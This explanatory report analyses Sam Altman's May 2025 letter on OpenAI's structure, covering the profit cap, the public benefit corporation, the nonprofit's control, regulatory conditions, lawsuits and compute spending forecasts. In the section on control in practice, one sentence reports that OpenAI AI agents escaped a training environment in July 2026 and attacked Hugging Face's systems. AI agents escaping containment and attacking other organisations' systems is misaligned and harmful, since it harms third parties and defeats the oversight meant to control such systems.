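# Sam Altman's May 2025 letter on OpenAI's structure and its forecast of computing costs

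## What the letter said and why it was written

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. A nonprofit controls it, which is unusual for a business of its size. On 5 May 2025 it published *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), a letter to employees from its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the for-profit arm beneath it would become a different kind of company, with ordinary shares. His reason was that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps, in time, trillions. At the time, OpenAI reported a market value of $300 billion and 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025).

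As that headline indicates, the letter was a reversal. Four months earlier OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

### From nonprofit laboratory to capped profits

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) later recalled that the founders had thought progress would come from the ideas of top researchers and that large computing clusters mattered less. By the company's count, cash donations came to $137 million.

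By 2019 the founders had changed their minds about computing and estimated that they would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not give that much, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but each investor's return was capped at a multiple of their investment, agreed in advance. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

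OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch used at the time, a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. If that stake's share of the profits reached $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

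The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI far exceeded expectations. Separately, the nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and investors agreed in writing that the company's obligation to its charter, a short statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

On paper, the nonprofit's board had complete authority over the business, but its most important decision, to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, stood for five days. OpenAI (2023) announced the removal on the 17th, saying the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within three days, 745 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to resign. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and by 22 November he was back, under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.

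Investors instead learned from the episode that a board with no duty to them could dismiss the chief executive overnight. In *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, Garrison Lovely traces the plan to remove nonprofit control to their reported unease. OpenAI itself explained the plan by the amount of money it needed.

### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old structure for shares in the new company, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said the hundreds of billions of dollars that major firms were investing in AI showed what its mission would require. It said investors were willing to help but, at this scale, "need conventional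 equity and less structural bespokeness".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The duty is a loose one. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares between them. At OpenAI's valuation of May 2025, that would be a stake worth $6 billion. (In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough.)

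No court had ruled on these duties until 29 July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge to a financing that would raise two investors' stake in a PBC from about 25% to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the decision as giving significant protection to PBC boards that are informed and disinterested. The PBC form therefore allows directors to put a mission ahead of profit but gives the public no way to make them do so. Whether they do depends heavily on who chooses them, and the December plan would have taken that choice away from the nonprofit.

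Two state attorneys general, who oversee charities on the public's behalf, could obstruct the restructuring. They were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

On 23 April 2025 more than thirty people and organisations sent both attorneys general an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). Ten of them had worked at OpenAI, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Three were Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The signatories asked the attorneys general to demand reasons for the restructuring, and to stop it so that the nonprofit kept control.

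Their case started from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which say the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one means to that end. The signatories argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for selling its control, because no sum of money would buy back the same influence over how AGI is developed. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The attorneys general would also lose enforcement power, because they can enforce a charity's duty to the public, but only stockholders can enforce a PBC's balancing duty.

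The signatories also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its capital structure required changing who controlled the company. OpenAI had justified its plan by saying that investors wanted a simpler structure and, in particular, were unfamiliar with profit caps. But a company can simplify its shares without changing who controls it.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that other AI laboratories were also PBCs (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The company was under pressure from other groups too. Twelve former employees had asked a federal judge for permission to give their views in Musk's lawsuit against the company, which a jury found in May 2026 had been filed too late. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups wanted Bonta to halt the plan, mainly because it feared the nonprofit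 would receive less than fair value.

Twelve days after the open letter, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control. Altman and Taylor both attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice more bluntly credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. None of these accounts mentions the open letter, so we can only guess at its influence. There is better evidence for the influence of the attorneys general, who could have blocked the transaction.

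### Two texts under one title

OpenAI published two texts together on 5 May. The first is a short introduction by Taylor, the board's chair, which states the board's decision in four bullet points: the nonprofit will continue to oversee and control OpenAI, the for-profit arm will become a PBC, the nonprofit will control that PBC and also be "a large shareholder" in it, and the mission stays the same. It contains no figures. The costs, the reason for dropping the cap and the vision of AI for everyone all come from Altman's letter below it, which Taylor presented as explaining "why we are so excited for this new direction".

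Altman began with the early days. Many people around OpenAI had then imagined AGI as an oracle for scientists and presidents, which only a few trusted people should handle. Altman now preferred "democratic AI", a tool that anyone could use for nearly anything, with few restrictions. Demand for it already exceeded supply: the company had to limit usage and run its systems slowly. From this shortage Altman moved to the need for a new structure, with three aims:

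- to operate and obtain resources in a way that makes OpenAI's services broadly available to all of humanity;
- to make the nonprofit "the largest and most effective nonprofit in history", using AI to bring about the outcomes that help people most;
- to deliver beneficial AGI, which for Altman includes work on safety and also making sure that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI".

Altman wrote that OpenAI is a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit, and that "That will not change." The letter does not mention the December plan, which would have changed this arrangement. Altman also presented the PBC as the standard form for AGI companies, naming Anthropic and Musk's xAI as examples. Unlike OpenAI, neither of those companies had a nonprofit board above it.

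In the letter's only sentence on the profit cap, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He did not explain why, but the 2019 announcement suggests a reason. The cap exists to capture an enormous windfall for the public, and a company with several strong rivals is much less likely to earn one. The cap would then complicate every fundraising round, and the nonprofit would rarely receive anything from it.

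Investors have little reason to insist on removing a profit cap that is very unlikely ever to limit their returns. Yet the open letter's signatories cited reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on the cap's removal. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the insistence, since unusual terms are a nuisance even when they are harmless. But a cap in single digits limits returns far sooner than a 100-fold one, and investors may well have thought they could reach it. The signatories had asked for the cap to stay, so the May letter refused that demand, although it met their central one, on control.

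It also left several questions open. The nonprofit's stake would be "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors", but Taylor declined to give its size on a call with reporters the same day, O'Brien and Beaty reported. In October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion. Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the same people as its own. Neither text defined "control" or mentioned a power to remove the PBC's directors or overrule them on safety. Both questions became part of the negotiations that followed. Jennings said that she would review whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Microsoft, the company's largest investor, was still negotiating.

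### The two cost passages

Altman wrote about cost twice. Near the top of the letter, he recalled that in OpenAI's early days the founders could not foresee a need for "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to train models and serve users". Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Later, under the first of the three aims, he wrote that making OpenAI's services broadly available to all of humanity "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions of dollars".

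Neither passage gives a deadline for the spending or identifies who would pay. Five hundred billion dollars is $50 billion a year if spent over ten years, but ten times that if spent in one. The figures are also hard to test because neither passage gives an accounting basis. The total might cover chips that OpenAI buys, rent that it pays to a cloud company, or the construction costs of partners who own the data centres and recover their outlay through that rent. Adding the construction costs to the rent would count some of the same chips twice.

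The word "currently" is puzzling on any of these readings. Altman more plausibly meant that the job, as it looked in 2025, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, spread over some number of years and some combination of payers. He can hardly have meant that OpenAI was already spending that much of its own money. Its latest funding round, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, came to $40 billion, and Goldman noted that OpenAI would get the full amount only if it finished restructuring by the end of the year.

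Altman wrote that making services available to everyone "may eventually" require trillions of dollars, but he did not mention compute in that sentence. Compute is surely the largest part of what he had in mind, given the complaint about usage limits a few lines earlier. But the wording could also cover power supply, buildings, staff and distribution, and "may eventually" describes a possibility with no deadline. The letter therefore does not support the claim that Altman promised to spend trillions on compute.

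The figures also measured different things. In 2019, $10 billion was an estimate of what it would take to build AGI. In December 2024, the hundreds of billions referred to what major companies were investing in AI. By May 2025, the figures referred to the cost of OpenAI's own task, which now included supplying the whole world. This last change matters more than the size of the numbers, because the cost of serving users grows with the number of users and how much each asks for, with no natural limit. Altman offered no calculation connecting any of these figures.

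### The argument as a chain

Put in order, Altman's case for the new structure has four steps:

1. Giving everyone access to AI takes far more compute than OpenAI has.
2. That much compute takes far more capital than OpenAI has raised.
3. Investors will supply capital on that scale only for ordinary shares, so the profit cap has to go.
4. The nonprofit's continued control keeps the company to its mission once the cap has gone.

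Altman cited rationing as evidence for the first step. The second step depends on computing costs exceeding what customers pay, which he assumed without argument. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) condensed both steps into the claim that access for everyone requires "compute, distribution, and capital".

The letter gives less support for the third step. Altman described ordinary shares as simpler but did not claim that investors insisted on them. OpenAI had made that claim in December. Part of the SoftBank money depended on the restructuring, which gives the claim some support, but OpenAI had also raised billions with the cap in place. Altman conceded to reporters that fundraising would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but said the new structure was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed.

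The fourth step does not follow from the other three. In December 2024, OpenAI had argued from nearly the same premises that the cost of AI required more capital and that raising it required conventional equity, and it had then proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The need for money was compatible with either keeping or ending that control. The difference by May was the position of the two attorneys general, and the strength of the promise to keep the nonprofit in control would depend on the terms they could get in writing.

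## Nonprofit control: what was promised, disputed and enacted

In his letter, Altman promised nonprofit control but did not define it. Critics argued over the following weeks about what it would mean in practice, and the two attorneys general negotiated its terms in the months after the letter.

### The reaction in May 2025

In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the new structure "not ideal but ultimately acceptable" because the old one had put investors off, forcing OpenAI to give away more of the company for the money it raised. He accepted it only if the nonprofit's control worked in practice, its shares matched the value of the profit rights it was giving up, and it spent the proceeds on its original mission. He feared that the nonprofit's control would consist only of extra votes as a shareholder, which would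 be of little use in a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model.

Mowshowitz saw one benefit that did not depend on the board standing up to Altman. He thought executives who wanted to put safety ahead of profit could do so with some protection from investors and their lawsuits. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom he quotes at length, doubted even this, because investors in a PBC can sue directors for neglecting their interests. Wiblin also recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in 2019 that the company did not become a PBC because a custom structure let it write its own binding rules, including full control by the nonprofit.

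Not For Private Gain (2025), the group behind the April open letter, wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May and made a legal argument for Wiblin's concern. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing for-profit company put the duty to the mission before any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a PBC would only have to balance the two. The power to dismiss directors would not solve the problem, because each replacement would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same decision. The group also repeated its April warning that the attorneys general would lose enforcement power.

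The objection about duties was more fundamental than the worry about votes, because no number of votes would resolve it. The group therefore asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to put the mission first, and for some means of enforcing that duty.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Axios that OpenAI was merely keeping the status quo and that nonprofit control had already failed to protect the mission. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, asked whether the investors who were to supply the trillions of dollars Altman forecast would dilute the nonprofit's control as well as its stake. Musk's lawyer called the announcement a dodge and continued the lawsuit.

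### OpenAI's reply

On 15 May, OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote to Bonta in answer to the California nonprofit coalition's petition, which dated from April, before the reversal. The letter became public after the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is far more specific about control than anything the company had published ten days earlier. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

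The lawyers argued from this that OpenAI was not selling or converting anything. The coalition had asked for a proper valuation of the nonprofit's assets, citing Musk's $97.4 billion bid of February 2025, and for their transfer to independent charities. The lawyers replied that control was not changing hands, so the bid was irrelevant and there was no sale to value. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

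The lawyers also returned to OpenAI's December 2024 claim that investors wanted conventional shares. They added that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, but they did not name any.

However, the reply largely confirmed the concern raised in Not For Private Gain about directors' duties. The lawyers presented the new arrangement as a continuation of the old one, but they acknowledged that PBC directors would have the usual balancing duty. Legally, the mission would have become one of three considerations for directors to balance, instead of their first priority.

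### What the end of the cap gave away

Nobody disputed that OpenAI would remove the profit cap. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, suspected that OpenAI's investors "may be cheering the most".

In the earlier example, the investor's share of the profits on a $10 million stake from 2019 grows to $3 billion. The nonprofit would have received the $2 billion above the cap, but without the cap the investor keeps it. The nonprofit loses more on stakes from later rounds, which had lower caps. Under a fivefold cap, for instance, it would have received $2.95 billion of the same $3 billion.

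In exchange the nonprofit got ordinary shares, about 26% of the total. These entitle it to part of any profits the company distributes, whereas under the cap it had to wait until investors reached their limits. Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how large the profits become. Suppose the caps add up to C and the nonprofit used to receive everything above C. If total profits are V, the two arrangements pay the same when V − C = 0.26V, or when V is about 1.35 times C. The nonprofit does better with shares if profits are below that level, but gives up 74 cents of every dollar above it. (This ignores later dilution, a small stake that the nonprofit already held, and some additional share rights described below.) Outsiders cannot work out the level in dollars because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps.

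Mowshowitz believed that most of the value lay in the upper range. He also rejected Altman's reason for dropping the cap, that there would be many great AGI companies. Several large rivals can each make enormous profits, and if competition did keep profits low, the cap would do no harm. Once the final terms were known, his *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* put the nonprofit's loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. That estimate depends on a substantial chance of profits in the trillions. The nonprofit's 26% stake will look much more generous to anyone who thinks such profits are very unlikely.

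### The recapitalization of October 2025

OpenAI completed the exchange on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and holders of capped interests received ordinary shares. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

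The Foundation's stake grew during the negotiations. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports from January 2025 that valued it at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the company's valuation. OpenAI raised the figure to more than $100 billion before the deal closed, and the final stake was worth about $130 billion.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the warrant pays out only if the shares that existed in October 2025 are then worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI did not say how many shares the Foundation could receive. The warrant restores part of what the Foundation lost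 when the cap was removed, which was an extra share of the gains from an extreme success. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

### The conditions on control

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before closing, the Foundation's control depends on a separate class of stock called Class N, not on the size of its stake. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock. New investors can reduce the Foundation's percentage without affecting these rights, which largely answers Oreskovic's question about dilution.

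The Foundation's control has two gaps. First, according to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's percentage does matter here. When it held 26%, removing a director it supported required about 90% of all the other shares. At 15%, about 78% would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, which limits what shareholders could gain. Second, the Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock.

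The largest change since May is that, on safety and security issues, PBC directors must now consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule is in the certificate of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain had wanted it, but it covers only part of what the group had asked for. On other matters, such as lobbying, directors still balance the mission against profit.

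The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power to act on those issues. It oversees safety practices in the development and release of models, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer at PBC board meetings. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority in more detail.

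California also kept a supervisory role. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum does not give California a veto over these changes, but the notice period gives it time to go to court. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the PBC must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

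Delaware's conditions were much the same, judging by the summary its Department of Justice published. Jennings too secured advance notice of significant changes in governance. She had hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction.

The recapitalization removed an earlier safeguard on AGI. OpenAI had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. After the recapitalization, the Foundation had no special right over AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer excluded it. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier management-level control.

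### Control in practice

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI justified the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It does avoid that, but if the Foundation ever considered removing the PBC's directors, most of its own directors would be judging themselves. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

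The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but he returned after five days, and most of the directors who dismissed him have since left.

The conditions required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, to the Foundation's board alone. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors then had no seat on the PBC's board.

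Critics judged in an *OpenAI Report Card*, published for the agreement's first anniversary, that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. They noted that Christiano joined only about six weeks before the deadline and suspected that the appointment was a public relations move. That seems a little ungenerous, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. But California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which suggests that an existing director would give up a seat on the PBC's board, and none did. Delaware's summary requires only that any two directors sit outside that board, and the critics accepted that the appointment met the requirement.

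Their evidence on conflicts of interest is more troubling. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Under the memorandum, a majority of PBC directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides who meets that standard.

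The critics also faulted OpenAI on safety. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, a group of its AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident was within the remit of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the development of models as well as their release. The critics wrote that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such clause. Not For Private Gain had recommended one in November 2025, arguing that part-time directors could not oversee thousands of employees alone. The omission seems to be a weakness in the agreement itself, because OpenAI could comply with every condition while leaving the committee too small to use its powers.

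### The Foundation's wealth and its grants

Altman's letter promised to make the nonprofit the most effective in history, and by the end of 2025 it was among the richest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports equity of about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. Those rights are presumably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not disclosed when it closed the deal. Later funding rounds have diluted the Foundation's 26% stake, though a smaller stake can be worth more if the company's valuation rises.

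The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) describes a single $40.5 million round of grants in December, which seems to account for nearly all of this. The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024.

The Foundation had held its new shares for only two months by the end of 2025, so it would be unfair to judge it by that year alone. At the recapitalization it committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, about 25 times the 2025 total but only 0.6% of its holdings. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that an equally important question is whether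 OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended. Grants cannot settle that question, so the Foundation's control over the business matters as well as its wealth.

### The lawsuits

Musk did not accept the attorneys general's agreement. His lawyer Marc Toberoff said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves.

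The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped them, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

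Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). His prospects on appeal looked poor. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that when he sued and what he knew by then are questions of fact, and that the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. In November 2026, California also sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

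## How much computing power OpenAI planned and bought

In his letter, Altman set no deadline for the spending he forecast and did not list what the money would buy. Over the next sixteen months, he and OpenAI gave much more specific figures. These are easy to misread because they cover different things over different periods, and because most are compute commitments, meaning announced or contracted plans to buy capacity over several years, rather than money already spent.

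### From $7 trillion to 30 gigawatts

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. The letter's figures were not high by comparison, but the earlier plan was for a whole industry rather than OpenAI's own budget.

Stargate is a closer precedent. Altman announced it at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion project with Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave, according to MyJoyOnline. It was to build 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity. Companies measure data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. OpenAI and its partners had therefore already announced a plan of this size when Altman wrote in May of a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Musk said Stargate lacked the funding.

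Spending in the trillions of dollars was a less familiar forecast for OpenAI alone. The letter said the company "may eventually" need that much, but in August 2025 Altman told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions on data centres in the not very distant future.

On 28 October 2025, the day the recapitalization closed, Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI was committed to developing a total of 30 GW of computing resources for $1.4 trillion. This was three times the capacity he had announced for Stargate. Thirty gigawatts would supply roughly 25 million American homes, according to the comparison in *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (Babu and Rooprai, 2026). Fortune (2025) gives the spending period as eight years, which makes the average $175 billion a year.

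At $1.4 trillion for 30 GW, each gigawatt comes to about $47 billion. MyJoyOnline reports a capital cost of "more than $40 billion" a gigawatt at the time, and Stargate's figure is $50 billion. The total therefore looks like the cost of building and equipping the data centres, whoever pays for them.

Altman also said he would eventually like OpenAI to add a gigawatt every week. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 52 gigawatts a year would cost about $2.1 trillion. He thought capital costs might halve over time, though he didn't say how, and the annual cost would then still be about $1 trillion. This is only an ambition, but it is the clearest indication of what the letter's "trillions" might mean.

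### The forecasts of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much smaller number, about $600 billion in planned spending by 2030, according to an unnamed person cited by Ghaffary (2026) in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. Babu and Rooprai's source described the same figure as "total compute spend". At about the same time, The Information cited internal financial documents in reporting that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The two figures probably describe the same plan under slightly different definitions.

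The forecast then rose. On 22 July the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI expected to spend around $750 billion on computing infrastructure through 2030, and Quartz (2026) attributes the increase to new deals with cloud providers. In September the Financial Times reported a higher figure, about $856 billion, from a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. That figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" from 2026 to the end of 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

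| Figure | When and from whom | What it covers | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | October 2025, Altman | 30 GW of computing resources | Eight years | $175 billion |
| About $600 billion | February 2026, unnamed sources on what OpenAI told investors | Total compute spending | Through 2030 | $120 billion |
| About $750 billion | July 2026, the Wall Street Journal | Computing infrastructure | Through 2030 | $150 billion |
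| About $856 billion | July 2026 presentation, reported in September | Computing power and infrastructure | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

(The averages for the $600 billion and $750 billion figures assume that the period starts in 2026.)

The last three rows suggest that OpenAI's plan grew by more than 40% in five months. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, makes that comparison but warns that the categories may not match. The $750 billion and $856 billion figures both date from July, and in September an unnamed source was still giving the New York Times the lower one. The presentation's higher figure therefore seems more likely to reflect a broader category than a $106 billion addition to OpenAI's plans within the month. If so, the real increase since February is nearer 25%.

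### Whether OpenAI retreated in February

Many people saw the February figure as a retreat. Futurism noted that $600 billion was "well under half" of the original $1.4 trillion, and inferred that Altman had realized the company might be "in way over its head". Investors had by then grown uneasy about technology companies' spending plans, so OpenAI had a motive to offer a smaller number.

But the two figures cover different periods. The eight years from October 2025 end in 2033, whereas the February forecast stops at the end of 2030. If OpenAI spent an even $175 billion a year, it would spend $875 billion in the first five years and $525 billion in the last three. The shorter period would then explain $525 billion of the $800 billion difference.

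Spending the same amount every year is also unrealistic, because data centres take years to build. Suppose instead that spending rises each year by the amount spent in the first, so that the second year costs twice as much as the first and the eighth costs eight times as much. The first five years would then account for 15/36 of the total (1 + 2 + ... + 5 out of 1 + 2 + ... + 8). That is about $583 billion of the $1.4 trillion, close to the $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors. The actual schedule may be quite different, but the October plan and the February forecast could both have been true.

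OpenAI's largest contracts seem to be weighted towards later years. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated that under a $300 billion contract, OpenAI would pay Oracle $25 billion in 2027 as the first sites open, $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2031, and $35 billion in 2032. On that schedule, $95 billion of the contract falls after 2030 and would not appear in the February figure.

The two figures may also count different things. The October total resembles a construction cost, while the February figure is what OpenAI expects to spend. That spending includes rent, which repays construction gradually and also covers electricity, staff and the owner's profit. Either figure could therefore be larger, depending on how much of each contract falls before 2031.

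Most of the apparent cut looks like a change of definition. Some of it may be real, since neither Ghaffary nor Babu and Rooprai reconcile the two numbers. But any real cut didn't last long, because the July forecast of $750 billion is well above the $583 billion that the October plan would imply by 2030 under steady growth.

Although the averages in the table are similar, at $175 billion and $171 billion a year, spending has to rise faster to reach such an average by 2030 than by 2033, because the early years of lower spending make up more of the shorter period. The similarity therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had simply returned to its October plan.

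### Money already spent

Actual spending is much smaller than any of these forecasts. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of this went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. Even if everything except sales and marketing had been compute, the total would have been about $28 billion, and the true figure must be lower because researchers' pay is in there too. (Babu and Rooprai write that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025. That is probably its cash burn, which leaves out whatever revenue covered.)

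The best figure for 2026 comes from the Musk trial, where Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 5 May that annual computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars in 2026. A Chinese dispatch, 新浪网's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), gives his 2026 estimate as $50 billion in its headline. That is more than 1,600 times the 2017 figure.

Spending of $50 billion in 2026 would also be only about 6% of the $856 billion in the July presentation. To reach that total, OpenAI would have to spend about $806 billion in 2027–2030, an average of about $200 billion a year, or four times the 2026 level. To reach the $750 billion forecast, it would have to average 3.5 times the 2026 level.

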